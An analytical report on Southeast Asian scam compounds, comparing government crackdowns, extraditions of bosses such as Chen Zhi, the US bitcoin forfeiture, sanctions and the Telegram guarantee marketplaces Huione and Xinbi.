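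A year and a half after Thailand's cuts, the same two militias still controlled most of the territory. Residents quoted in Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns* thought the scam business around Myawaddy had shrunk only slightly. Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who maps the compounds using satellite images, thought the business was growing fast. Both could be right, because Ruser's images cover the whole border and the residents were describing only one township.

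### South Korea, Thailand and Cambodia

The death of the young South Korean near Bokor mountain caused an outcry in South Korea in October 2025. The government banned travel to Bokor and two Cambodian border towns and sent a delegation led by a vice foreign minister. On 18 October a charter flight brought home 64 South Koreans, most of whom Cambodian police had detained as scam suspects. The two governments then agreed to set up a joint police team for cases involving Koreans.

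Cambodia's government, unlike Myanmar's, controls its territory, and it met these demands within weeks. But the demands concerned Koreans, and the wider clearance of compounds came mostly between December and April. By then the United States had charged the tycoon Chen Zhi, China wanted him too, and Cambodia was at war with Thailand.

The war between Thailand and Cambodia grew out of an old border dispute. Fighting broke out in July 2025, stopped after five days, and resumed on 7 December. Thai forces hit at least six casino and hotel complexes with known links to scams. One was the O'Smach Resort, whose owner, the Cambodian politician Ly Yong Phat, had been under American sanctions since 2024. Shelling there killed a security guard and wounded at least five people. Witnesses said managers refused to let foreign workers leave and made some of them keep working while explosions shook the building.

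Thailand said it struck the buildings because Cambodian troops were using them to store weapons and launch drones. Cambodia denied this, and CSIS found no independent confirmation of either account. The Thai military also spoke of a war on a "Scam Army", language that was useful to the government because an election was due in February.

Thai troops seized O'Smach and kept it. They showed it to journalists in April 2026, and *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (Wu, 2026) described 157 buildings on 80 hectares, 29 of them for scam offices. Thai officers estimated that at least 10,000 people had lived there. A 24-page character sketch on one desk, written for use on Americans, described "Mila", a widow who had made her money trading gold options.

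Scamming had stopped at O'Smach, unlike at most of the sites in Myawaddy. But Cambodia's defence ministry said in August that the Thai positions were keeping 366 villagers from their homes (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *ASEAN Observer Team Inspects Unlawful Thai Military Positions in Oddar Meanchey Province*, 2026). In September Hun Manet called Thailand's campaign against scams a pretext for attacking Cambodia (Wong, *Cambodia accuses Thailand of using scam crackdowns as excuse for attacks*, 2026). Thailand and Cambodia need each other's police to trace traffickers, and they are now less likely to cooperate. Loughlin (2025) also pointed out that far more of Cambodia's compounds lie near Vietnam, out of reach of Thai guns.

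### The Philippines bans its own industry

In July 2024 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. banned the Philippines' offshore gambling operators, firms with government licences to take online bets from abroad, mostly from China. Police had repeatedly found scam rooms and trafficked workers on their premises. He gave the regulator until the end of the year to close them all.

China had urged the Philippines to ban online gambling since 2019, so the ban was not purely a domestic decision. But the Philippine state controlled the territory, issued the licences, and could enforce its order without a militia's consent. The licensed industry closed. A ban on licences has less effect on people who operate without one, and Manila's investigators still faced the 36-hour limit on filing charges that they described to Gil. Some operators left the country. By autumn 2024, USIP noted, syndicates leaving the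 Philippines and Laos were being offered space in DKBA territory in Myanmar.

### Three explanations

Governments that succeeded might have done so because the host country depended on them, because whoever controlled the territory wanted the compounds closed, or because they asked for something the host could easily give.

| Episode | Who held the ground | Their dependence on the pressing state | Main demand | Six to twelve months later |
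|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wa State, 2023 | Wa army | Heavy, on China | Suspects and Chinese workers | No independent count of sites |
| Kokang, 2023 | Pro-military militia, then MNDAA | Heavy, on China | The families and Chinese workers | Industry gone, many operators in Myawaddy |
| Myawaddy, 2025 | KNA and DKBA | Supplies from Thailand, which they replaced | Visible action, release of workers | Most sites checked were larger |
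| Cambodia, October 2025 | Cambodian government | Moderate, on South Korea | Safety and return of Koreans | Large sites disrupted, after pressure from several states |
| O'Smach, December 2025 | Cambodia, then Thai army | Not relevant after seizure | Disputed | Site empty, border still tense |
| Philippines, 2024 | Philippine government | Its own decision | Closure | Licensed firms closed, some operators abroad |

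Dependence explains fairly well who hands over people. The Wa gave in within weeks of the warrants. But it explains closures poorly, because Myanmar's military also needed China and still refused to act against Kokang. The difference seems to be what each would lose by complying. The Wa could raid compounds and stay in charge of Wa State, whereas the military would have lost the militia that held Kokang for it. The Myawaddy militias depended on Thailand only for things they could buy elsewhere.

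Peng emphasizes territory, specifically who controls the roads, bridges and crossings that compounds rely on for workers and supplies. In Kokang, a new group took control of them. In Myawaddy, sanctions, power cuts, diplomacy and a rebel attack each hit a different part of the system, but Chit Thu's militia kept control of the crossings. O'Smach also fits this explanation, since its offices emptied because soldiers moved in. The Wa are an exception, because they raided their own compounds without any change of control. This suggests that a group already in control may also turn against the industry if someone makes it damaging enough to the group's leaders personally.

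Peng's account also compares only two places, so almost any difference between them could explain why the outcomes differed. Peng names three conditions that came together in Kokang (an anti-scam cause that suited China, an army in position, and a neighbour whose border controls worked in the same direction) and finds them missing or weaker in Myawaddy. But China's border controls are also much tighter than Thailand's, and the MNDAA was a stronger army in Kokang than the KNU was in Myawaddy.

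The pressing state's aims explain what happened afterwards better than either of the other factors. China demanded the handover of its citizens and the people who had defrauded them, and it got both. It then built closer ties with Myanmar's military, whose allies were running the compounds further south. South Korea also asked mainly for its own people. A host can meet such demands and keep most of the industry, and the operators can help by leaving that country's citizens alone.

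These six episodes cannot settle the question. They are the ones that made the news, so they leave out quiet requests, whether the host government acted on them or ignored them. Several governments usually pressed at once, so their effects are hard to separate. The episodes also overlap. Some of the businesses that left Kokang turned up in Myawaddy, so counting Kokang as a success and Myawaddy as a failure partly counts the same people twice.

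### New victims and new countries

Scam operators changed their targets as well as their locations. USIP found that the zones under Chit Thu had shifted away from Chinese victims by 2024. Tower describes the same shift inside China, where convicted scammers who had returned home could not find legal work with a criminal record and started small operations aimed at foreigners. One of these operations had the motto "We only scam foreigners." Official records from one town in Shandong province describe a syndicate that defrauded more than 66,000 Indians between June 2023 and January 2024. The practice became so common that Chinese police ran campaigns explaining that scamming foreigners is also a crime.

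Chinese pressure is probably not the only reason the compounds turned to victims outside China. Americans and Europeans have more money to lose. When China called its citizens home during the pandemic, criminal groups replaced them by trafficking workers, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Workers from other countries spoke other languages, which made victims in those countries easier to reach. But the timing fits Chinese pressure as a cause, and avoiding Chinese victims was an obvious way to escape the attention of Chinese police.

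Evidence of moves to other continents is thinner. An employee at one Myawaddy compound told Kinetz that about 100 people from KK Park had stayed there for a week. He had heard that most of them went on to Cambodia, Mauritius and mainland Africa. CSIS reports that scam centres have appeared in Timor-Leste and Peru since the Mekong crackdowns began, but a centre in Peru could have local founders, and GI-TOC warns that researchers still know little about who runs scam centres in Latin America. Le's interviews are firmer evidence because they follow particular people, Cambodian bosses who went to Nigeria and Timor-Leste.

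Traffic between Myanmar and Cambodia runs in both directions. After the KK Park raid, Telegram advertisements offered displaced workers flights from Yangon to Phnom Penh, just as Cambodia's crackdown was gathering pace. Thai police caught the two alleged managers of Shunda Park as they tried to get from Cambodia back into Myanmar.

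## Court records of extraditions, trials and seized assets

When police catch a scam boss abroad, more than one country may want to try him. The suspect in the largest case so far is Chen Zhi, the founder and chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian property and finance conglomerate. He ended up in Chinese custody, and the United States took his bitcoin.

### The American case against Chen Zhi

A federal grand jury in Brooklyn indicted Chen on 8 October 2025 for conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. On 14 October, while he was still at large, prosecutors published the charges, and the United States and Britain sanctioned his group.

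The US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* (2025) summarises the allegations against Chen, the group's chairman. Prosecutors say he ran compounds across Cambodia from about 2015, behind dozens of companies in more than 30 countries. They say he kept photographs of beatings and profit ledgers that recorded which scam ran from which room. In one exchange about workers who had "caused trouble", he allegedly specified that they should not be "beaten to death". A network in Brooklyn allegedly moved millions of dollars for the group, taken from more than 250 victims. Chen faces up to 40 years in prison if convicted.

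No outside monitor of the compounds has had access to ledgers like these, but they are still one side's account. Chen denies all the charges, and since he is in China, an American jury may never see the evidence.

The indictment also refers to seven co-conspirators only by number. 凤凰网's *太子集团又一“幕后大佬”找到了* (2026), a Chinese report, describes how journalists from The Straits Times and OCCRP identified "Co-conspirator 2", who allegedly ran the group's "risk control" by watching police investigations and cultivating officers. They compared the career described in the indictment with Cambodian company records and found a businessman who had chaired the same firm in the same years. The US Treasury has sanctioned the firm but not the man, and would not explain why. No prosecutor has charged him. He allegedly bought a yacht worth more than $3 million for a senior foreign official, whom prosecutors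 have not named either.

### Why Chen went to China

Chen comes from the Chinese province of Fujian and had become a Cambodian citizen. A royal decree revoked his citizenship in December 2025. Cambodian police arrested him on 6 January 2026, and by 8 January he was in Chinese custody in Beijing.

Cambodia's constitution bars the government from arresting and deporting its citizens unless an extradition agreement applies. Once Chen was a foreigner, the government could remove him with much less procedure. Two days left no time for a contested hearing, though press reports usually call the transfer an extradition.

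The public record points to separate American and Chinese investigations of Chen, though some coverage has credited a joint one. Cambodia said it acted at China's request, after months of cooperation with Chinese authorities. The US Department of Justice thanked Britain's National Crime Agency, the Isle of Man police and the British Foreign Office, but no Chinese agency. In November 2025, a Chinese state cybersecurity agency suggested that the United States had stolen Chen's bitcoin by hacking, according to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026). A Justice Department spokesperson later praised the American seizure and China's actions together as a "successful disruption" of the group.

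Cambodia had practical reasons to send Chen to China. China is a major investor in Cambodia, and the two countries have an extradition treaty, whereas the United States has none with Cambodia. An American trial would also have been public, and Chen, facing 40 years in prison, would have had a strong reason to testify in exchange for a shorter sentence. Prosecutors allege that he bribed officials to protect his compounds, so his testimony could have embarrassed people in Phnom Penh, though nobody has shown that this fear determined where he was sent.

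Chen's Chinese case has moved slowly. Caixin's *押解回国半年后 跨境赌诈犯罪集团头目陈志被批捕* (2026) reports that prosecutors approved his formal arrest on 6 July for fraud, running casinos, illegal business operations, intentional injury and copyright infringement. They had dropped an earlier allegation of concealing criminal proceeds. The copyright count may relate to his youth, when, according to Caixin, he made his first money by hacking unofficial servers of an online game. *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the injury offence can carry the death penalty if it causes death, or causes severe injury by especially cruel means. The headline uses the word "charges", but a formal arrest in China comes before an indictment. Caixin's late-October profile of the group, *【商圈】太子集团群魔录* (2026), still mentioned neither an indictment nor a trial.

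Cambodia has since sent two of Chen's associates to China. In April 2026 it handed over Li Xiong, the chairman of Huione, a Cambodian payments group that the United States had cut off from its banking system as a money-laundering concern. Caixin describes him as a core member of Prince Group who ran its laundering channels and may have handled more than $24 billion in cryptocurrency. As of October, he and Chen were both in China with no reported trial. *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Ren followed in June and that Chinese police accuse him of founding a group that ran several gambling sites aimed at Chinese citizens. Including Chen, Cambodia sent three senior suspects to China in six months and, as far as is publicly known, none to the United States.

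### She Zhijiang and the Kokang families

Thailand took much longer to extradite She Zhijiang, the developer behind the scam city of Shwe Kokko. Like Chen, he was a Chinese-born Cambodian citizen. Thai police arrested him in Bangkok in August 2022 at the request of China, which wanted him for running illegal online gambling. He fought extradition in the Thai courts, saying he had once worked for Chinese intelligence and would be in danger if he returned. An appeal court ruled against him in November 2025, and Thailand sent him to China two days later.

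As far as is known, the heads of Kokang's ruling families got no such hearing before Myanmar's military, which was losing a war at the time, handed them over. In September 2025 a court in the Chinese city of Wenzhou sentenced 39 people in the Ming family's case, 11 of them to death, for crimes that included fraud, running illegal casinos and killings. China executed the 11 in January 2026. In November 2025 a court in Shenzhen sentenced five people in the Bai family's case to death, among them Bai Suocheng, Kokang's former leader. Bai died of illness, and China executed the other four in February 2026.

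No other country has punished compound bosses so heavily. But the public knows these trials mainly through court announcements and state media, which report little of the defence's case. Those executed can also no longer describe their dealings with Myanmar's army.

### What decides an extradition

| Suspects | Where police held them | Who wanted them | How the case moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Zhi | Cambodia | United States and China | Lost citizenship, in China two days after arrest |
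| Li Xiong | Cambodia | China | Handed over in April 2026 |
| She Zhijiang | Thailand | China | 39 months, mostly in the courts |
| Ming and Bai groups | Myanmar | China | Handed over during a war, 15 later executed |
| Two alleged managers of Shunda Park | Thailand | United States | Arrested on immigration charges |

Treaties explain only part of this. She Zhijiang was able to contest his extradition for three years under the treaty between Thailand and China. The men holding the Kokang families sent them to China without any such procedure because they needed China's goodwill.

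Many states refuse to extradite their own citizens. China never extradites its citizens and has no extradition treaty with the United States, so Chen's removal to Beijing makes an American trial very unlikely, although the indictment stands. Cambodia avoided the same obstacle by revoking his Cambodian citizenship, which it could do because he was naturalised. Doing this to a politician born in Cambodia would be much harder, so foreign-born bosses are easier to surrender than the local owners and officials who protect them.

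Dual criminality seldom blocks a fraud case, since fraud is a crime almost everywhere. Gambling cases are harder. Cambodia licenses casinos, while China prosecutes people who run them for Chinese customers, so dual criminality might have come up in a court hearing on Chen's casino count. The case against She was simpler because Thailand bans most gambling. China applies a similar test when it tries foreigners like Bai for crimes abroad against Chinese citizens, since its criminal code excludes acts that are not punishable where they took place.

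The host state's interest seems to have mattered most. Cambodia had sheltered Chen for a decade but gave him up within three months of the American indictment, once keeping him had become damaging. When two states want the same suspect, the host can hand him to the one it needs more, or to the one whose courts are less likely to embarrass it.

### The fight over 127,271 bitcoin

American prosecutors could pursue Chen's money without his presence. On the day they published the indictment, they filed a civil forfeiture action against about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth $15 billion. In a civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself. It can win without convicting anyone, but it has to show that the property more likely than not came from crime or was involved in laundering.

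Prosecutors say Chen laundered stolen money through LuBian, a bitcoin mining business in China and Iran that was once the world's sixth largest. Mining uses electricity and computing power to produce new coins. Chen allegedly boasted that his profit was large "because there is no cost", since victims had paid for everything. He kept his coins in 25 digital wallets and held the keys himself.

In December 2020 somebody emptied LuBian's wallets of coins then worth about $3.5 billion. The coins stayed put until June 2024, when they moved to new wallets. In October 2025 the United States announced that it had them, but it has not said how it got them. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a blockchain research firm, told Bloomberg that the episode could have been a hack, an internal theft or a government operation. James McGovern, a former federal prosecutor, defended the secrecy because disclosure could spoil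 future investigations. The secrecy also prevents other police forces from copying the method. The seizure may have depended on a single weakness in how LuBian generated its keys.

Dozens of parties have claimed the coins, including Chen. On 10 March 2026 his lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the case and to make the government explain the seizure. Prosecutors replied that he has no standing. American courts can refuse to hear a fugitive who contests a forfeiture while avoiding the criminal case, but the statute exempts people in custody elsewhere for crimes committed there. China's arrest of Chen may therefore have helped his claim in the Brooklyn case.

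Other claimants hold American court judgments against Iran for sponsoring terrorism and argue that the coins were Iranian. L33tz reports in *9/11 Families File Claim Over US Bitcoin Holdings* that they include families of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Prosecutors say the link to Iran is very weak.

Anyone defrauded by Prince Group's scams after December 2020 cannot trace a payment into these coins, because the coins had already left Chen's wallets. Earlier victims would have to trace their money through a mining business that spent it on electricity and machines. American law allows remission, in which the Justice Department pays victims out of forfeited property without requiring them to trace their money. But the department can choose whether to grant remission, and only after the government has won the property. In March the government was still arguing that it was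 entitled to the coins.

A British case unconnected to the compounds shows how long a dispute over who owns seized assets can last. British police hold 61,245 bitcoin from a fraud on Chinese investors, worth about $5.1 billion. Daodu (2026), in *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin*, reports a ruling of 12 October that Chinese law decides what rights the victims have in the coins. Victims who own a share would gain from the rise in price, but if they are only owed what they lost, most of the increase could go to the state. The same dispute could arise over Chen's bitcoin. At the price implied by the British figure, his coins were worth about $10.6 billion in October 2026, three times their value when they disappeared.

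### The Scam Center Strike Force

In November 2025 the US attorney's office in Washington set up the Scam Center Strike Force with the FBI and the Secret Service to pursue the compounds that target Americans. By February 2026 the strike force had "restrained" more than $580 million in cryptocurrency, meaning that the owners could not move it. The total had reached $1.08 billion by 24 November, according to the US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force* page.

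That is about 15 per cent of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, but it isn't a total of money returned to victims. Some of it is on hold because cryptocurrency companies agreed to freeze it, and prosecutors must still win forfeiture before they can repay anyone. The Strike Force says it aims to repay victims but gives no total for repayments.

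US prosecutions have reached few scam compound bosses. The main case is against Huang Xingshan and Jiang Wen Jie, the alleged managers of Shunda Park, the Myanmar compound that the KNU seized in November 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* (2026) describes Huang as an enforcer who took part in punishing workers, and Jiang as the head of a team that targeted Americans. Thailand arrested both on immigration charges, which are quicker to bring than an extradition case. The Justice Department announced its charges in April but did not say that either man had reached an American court. Both are Chinese nationals, so China could also seek their return.

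Arrest totals for the Scam Center Strike Force's joint operation in May vary. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026) lists seven arrests in Thailand, while Fox News reported 63 for the whole operation, which Meta led with several companies and police forces. None of the ten announcements on the Strike Force's page in late November had a conviction in its headline. The unit was a year old, and a complex fraud case can easily take longer than that.

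After the Strike Force seized a fake investment site belonging to the Tai Chang compound in Myanmar, the operators launched a near-copy under another name, which the Strike Force also had to seize. It has seized 503 other fake investment sites as well. The FBI's Operation Level Up, which found those sites, may have done more for victims by warning them. By March 2026 it had contacted 8,935 people, 77 per cent of whom did not know that they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $562.7 million, or about $63,000 each. That figure depends on a guess about how much more each person would have paid, but any money saved this way does not have to be recovered in court.

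### The business after its leaders left

Chen's arrest damaged Prince Group's legal businesses, and Cambodia's central bank put Prince Bank into liquidation within days. Elsewhere, Hong Kong froze assets belonging to Chen, and Taiwan prosecuted several associates. The London home of Hu Xiaowei, the group's alleged second-in-command, was also frozen, and a Caixin headline valued it at 470 million yuan (about $68 million). Singapore police are investigating Hu and another Chinese national for money laundering, according to AsiaOne's *2 Chinese associates of alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi being investigated* (2026). None of these foreign actions needed Cambodia's consent, because the group had put its profits in places with working courts.

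It is hard to stop scamming by arresting the person at the top. She Zhijiang was in a Bangkok jail from August 2022, and Shwe Kokko stayed in business throughout. American prosecutors say that after Huang and Jiang lost their compound in November 2025, they moved to another one in Cambodia and tried to continue the same fraud. In May 2026, four months after Chen's removal, Cambodian police raided Prince Plaza in Phnom Penh, and Caixin reported that scam groups were moving from Cambodia to Indonesia.

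The comparison between Chen Zhi's compounds and Shwe Kokko has a weakness. She Zhijiang developed Shwe Kokko, but a militia guarded it and was still there after his arrest. Chen, if the indictment is right, arranged his compounds' political protection himself, so his arrest could have harmed them more. But it came during Cambodia's wider crackdown, and nobody has separated the effects of the two.

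### Workers who committed fraud under duress

According to the charges against Jiang, someone on his team took more than $3 million from a single American, and the organisation celebrated the theft as a model. Prosecutors also say that Shunda's workers were trafficked and held by force. If so, the person who took the money was also a victim, and the prosecutors charged Jiang as the supervisor.

Duress is a narrow defence in most legal systems. The accused must have faced a threat of death or serious injury, had no reasonable way out, and not have entered the situation knowingly. These conditions fit a person held at gunpoint more clearly than a compound worker, who may have typed messages for a year under debt, fines, a confiscated passport and occasional beatings. He may have had a chance to buy his way out, or known from the start that the job was dishonest and discovered only later that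 he could not leave. Some captives are promoted and begin to supervise others.

Trafficking law instead focuses on how the person came to be there. Under the UN's trafficking protocol, a worker's consent does not count if the recruiter used deception or force. The South-East Asian states' convention on trafficking says governments should "consider" not punishing victims for unlawful acts directly related to the trafficking. That leaves much to the officer at the border, who has a few minutes and no documents, and who would hear the same story from a willing fraudster as from a victim. An officer lenient enough to avoid jailing people who were tortured will also release some willing fraudsters.

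The decision also affects the cases against bosses. FBI agents interviewed dozens of former Shunda workers and searched thousands of phones and hard drives, which supports the charges against Huang and Jiang. A government that convicts or deports workers as soon as it finds them loses their testimony. Some of the thousands of foreigners Cambodia deported during its crackdown must have known who ran the buildings they worked in.

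## Payment data on sanctions and the Telegram marketplace bans

Courts can do little about scam bosses they cannot get into custody, but the US Treasury can still sanction them. It has listed Cambodian politicians and Myanmar militia commanders who are unlikely ever to be extradited. Payment data give some idea of how well these sanctions work. Scam groups move much of their money in USDT, a stablecoin issued by Tether, and anyone can see USDT transfers on a public blockchain, though not who owns the wallets.

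### How sanctions reach a foreign business

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the American sanctions list. A designation freezes the property of the listed person and of any company in which listed people together own 50 per cent or more. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*, a firm can face civil penalties even if it did not know it was breaking the rules, and a foreign bank that deals with a listed person risks sanctions itself.

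The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) uses Section 311 measures to target institutions. It publishes a finding that an institution is a "primary money laundering concern", proposes a rule, and later makes the rule final. FinCEN issued its finding on Huione Group, the Cambodian payments conglomerate that served Prince Group, on 1 May 2025 and the final rule on 14 October. The rule does not freeze assets, as a designation does, but it closes correspondent accounts to Huione. According to the US Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks*, it also requires American banks to take reasonable steps to refuse payments involving Huione that arrive through another foreign bank.

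Sanctions and marketplace bans affect cryptocurrency only through companies with something to lose, such as the exchanges that turn coins into bank money, the messaging apps where criminals find each other, and Tether. Neither can stop one private wallet from sending USDT to another.

### The designations since 2024

| Date | Government | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | US | Cambodian tycoon Ly Yong Phat, his L.Y.P. Group and four of his hotels and resorts |
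| 5 May 2025 | US | Saw Chit Thu and his militia, the KNA |
| 29 May 2025 | US | Funnull Technology, a computer infrastructure firm in the Philippines |
| 8 September 2025 | US | 12 companies and 7 people in Cambodia and Myanmar |
| 14 October 2025 | US, UK | Prince Group (146 targets on the American list), plus the final Huione rule |
| 26 March 2026 | UK | Xinbi, a guarantee marketplace |
| 23 April 2026 | US | Cambodian senator Kok An and his network, 29 targets in all |
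| 23 June 2026 | US | 35 more Prince Group targets, plus a proposal to extend the Huione rule |
| 9 September 2026 | US | Xinbi and two app developers that served it |
| 5 November 2026 | US | 45 more Prince Group targets, plus the alleged head of a compound in Madagascar |
| 19 November 2026 | US | Zhao Hui, a Cambodian compound owner, two of his firms and two DKBA commanders |

Ly Yong Phat's O'Smach Resort was still holding foreign workers when Thai shells hit it, fifteen months after he was sanctioned. Saw Chit Thu's militia was escorting scam operators to a new complex sixteen months after he was. The DKBA was already under US sanctions when OFAC added its new commander-in-chief, who took over in December 2025. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Scam Center Operator and Burma Militia Commanders* (2026) reports that he and a colonel were sanctioned for their roles in a force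 that still guards compounds. Freezing accounts in New York doesn't close the compounds, because these men earn their scam income from land they control.

Prince Group had more to lose abroad. It owned a bank, property in several countries and a 99-year lease on an island in Palau. The US Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* credits the October designation with prompting other countries to seize and freeze assets worth billions of dollars. But the Treasury is judging its own work, and American prosecutors published Chen Zhi's indictment on the same day as the designation, so the designation's effect is hard to isolate. Prince Bank was also designated in October, but it went into liquidation only after Chen's arrest.

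The later rounds of Prince Group sanctions, which brought the total to about 225 people and companies, show how much the first round missed. In October 2025, OFAC listed Hu Xiaowei, the group's alleged second-in-command, under an alias, as a director of the company that held the Palau lease. It did not list him under his own name until June 2026, when it also listed eleven companies he controlled. Greig (2026), in *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates*, reports that another official, Chen Bo, moved Japanese and Cambodian properties and businesses to his wife and an associate before OFAC sanctioned him. The Treasury says that other executives passed money to shell companies, relatives and assistants. Shell companies are cheap to replace, and the eight months between OFAC's first and second lists left time to replace them.

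The November listings also show some scam operations moving elsewhere. American prosecutors accuse Chui Kok Wa, a Malaysian, of fleeing the crackdown in Cambodia and setting up again in Madagascar within months, where he allegedly stole $516,695 from 74 victims' wallets.

### How a guarantee marketplace works

Scammers need to buy things from people they have no reason to trust. Guarantee marketplaces solve this problem with deposits, much as online shops rely on card companies to refund buyers.

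A seller opening a shop on the marketplace contacts an administrator and pays a security deposit in USDT. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* found that sellers of phishing kits or malware typically deposit a few thousand dollars, and money launderers between $20,000 and $70,000. One small currency dealer sent 2.8 USDT to test the address, then 10,500 USDT. After receiving the deposit, the administrator gives the seller a chat channel, usually on Telegram, where customers can get in touch.

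After agreeing on a deal, the buyer and seller move into a shared chat with an administrator. The buyer pays into escrow, the seller delivers, and the administrator releases the money. If they disagree, the administrator settles the dispute and can compensate the buyer from the seller's deposit. Many users also keep their money in wallets that the marketplace provides with almost no identity checks. The wallets pool everyone's funds, so an investigator who follows a stolen payment into the marketplace often can't tell which outgoing payment belongs to the same person.

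The sellers offer money laundering, stolen data, fake identity papers, AI deepfake tools and satellite internet equipment. Some sell tasers and electrified shackles, according to *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the blockchain tracing firm Elliptic, wrote the commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank.

Huione Guarantee, which belonged to Huione Group, was the largest of these markets. It opened in 2021 and later changed its name to Haowang Guarantee. Robinson puts its lifetime transactions at $31 billion or more, compared with $216 million for Silk Road, once the best-known drug market on the dark web.

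### The bans of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 Telegram banned the channels of Huione Guarantee and its smaller rival, Xinbi. The two sold similar services to overlapping customers, so comparing them is about as close to an experiment as this field offers.

Huione's marketplace collapsed, though the tracing firms disagree on how fast. According to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*, Elliptic found in June 2025 that the USDT flowing into Huione had dropped to almost nothing. TRM Labs still counted $30 million a day that summer, the same as just before the ban and half the 2024 peak. By early 2026, TRM's *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* also put the fall at nearly 100 per cent. TRM's earlier count may have included money that belonged to Huione's successor, since TRM found the same sellers using the same wallets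 on both marketplaces.

Huione told its sellers to move to a successor, Tudou Guarantee, in which it owned a 30 per cent stake, and Tudou's daily intake rose nearly 70-fold. Robinson calls this closer to a rebranding than a closure. Tudou's activity later fell by about 74 per cent, and in January 2026 it announced it was shutting down.

Xinbi came back on Telegram under the same username. Its daily inflows were up by almost 90 per cent that summer and had roughly doubled by 22 December.

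### What the totals count

| Published | Source | Total for Xinbi since 2022 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Elliptic | $8.4 billion | Transactions |
| Early 2026 | TRM Labs | $8.9 billion | Money received |
| Early 2026 | TRM Labs | $17.9 billion | All movements through its wallets |
| Mid-2026 | Elliptic, in RUSI | $21 billion | Transactions |
| September 2026 | US Treasury | Over $24 billion | Cryptocurrency and ordinary currency |
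| September 2026 | TRM Labs | Over $36 billion | Transactions |

Some of these figures differ because Xinbi kept trading between the dates they cover. The totals also depend on how transactions are counted. TRM's $17.9 billion is almost exactly twice the $8.9 billion it says Xinbi received, which suggests that TRM counts each dollar when it comes in and again when it goes out. If TRM's September figure, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee* (2026), was calculated the same way, Xinbi had received about $18 billion, less than the Treasury's total. TRM's early-2026 article also gives $16.4 billion in one passage and $17.9 billion in another.

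Elliptic and TRM must be tracking different sets of wallets, because dates and double counting don't fully explain the difference between their figures for Xinbi. Elliptic's figure for May 2025 is nearly as high as TRM's count of money received by early 2026, although Xinbi grew quickly in the eight months between them.

The totals for Huione vary even more. Robinson counts $103 billion passing through its payments arm, Huione Pay, and TRM counts $96 billion received by the whole group. FinCEN, which had to justify a legal rule, attributed $4 billion in illicit proceeds to Huione between August 2021 and January 2025. Its announcement itemised only about $373 million of that. Turnover is a poor measure of crime, although Robinson argues that little of the marketplaces' business is legitimate.

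Most of these numbers come from firms that sell tracing services to police, banks and exchanges. Elliptic helped the Secret Service freeze Xinbi's money, and Elliptic's total matches the Treasury's. The firms gain customers when the problem looks large and traceable. Outsiders can't check the totals because the firms don't publish their lists of who owns which wallets, although the blockchain is public. Changes over time in a single firm's figures are safer to use than the totals, provided the firm hasn't added wallets to its list over that period.

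### Whether the total fell

CertiK's *In-Depth Research on the Telegram Escrow Market* gives monthly deposits for 20 marketplaces still operating in 2026, so it excludes Huione and Tudou. A total for the whole trade therefore has to combine several sources.

The estimate below bases Xinbi's level before the ban on Elliptic's figure of just over $1 billion for the last quarter of 2024, which BeInCrypto reported. It uses TRM's growth rate to calculate the level in the summer of 2025, and Robinson's $35 million a day for mid-2026. Huione's level before the ban is less certain. TRM puts it at $30 million a day. But Elliptic found that Tudou's inflows matched Huione's old level, and Tudou handled $14.6 billion, nearly all of it in the eight months after the ban, which is almost $60 million a day.

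| Estimated inflow per quarter | If Huione took $30 million a day | If Huione took $60 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the ban | $3.8 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Summer 2025, with Tudou in Huione's place | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Mid-2026, Xinbi alone | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion |

Under both assumptions, the total rose after Telegram's ban because Tudou replaced Huione and Xinbi also grew. By mid-2026, after Tudou had closed, the total was about 15 per cent below its pre-ban level under one assumption and about half that level under the other. Smaller markets would add perhaps a tenth to the last row.

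CertiK's figures suggest the opposite for the winter. It counted $2.4 billion to $2.5 billion a month across 20 markets in December 2025 and January 2026, a rate of more than $7 billion a quarter, without Huione or Tudou. But it also shows those markets taking only tens of millions a month until October 2025, which can't be right if Xinbi alone took over $1 billion in one quarter of 2024. CertiK probably missed Xinbi's older wallets, so some of the sudden growth in its figures is likely due to better detection.

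CertiK gives two figures for payments received in April 2026, $92 million and $1.22 billion. The smaller looks like a misprint for $920 million, the amount received by 22 April, which would scale to about $1.25 billion for the full month. The larger is about 40 per cent below March, and CertiK attributes the drop to Britain's 26 March sanctions on Xinbi. Some sellers did suspend business, but Cambodia's crackdown was also emptying compounds that spring, so Xinbi may have been losing customers anyway.

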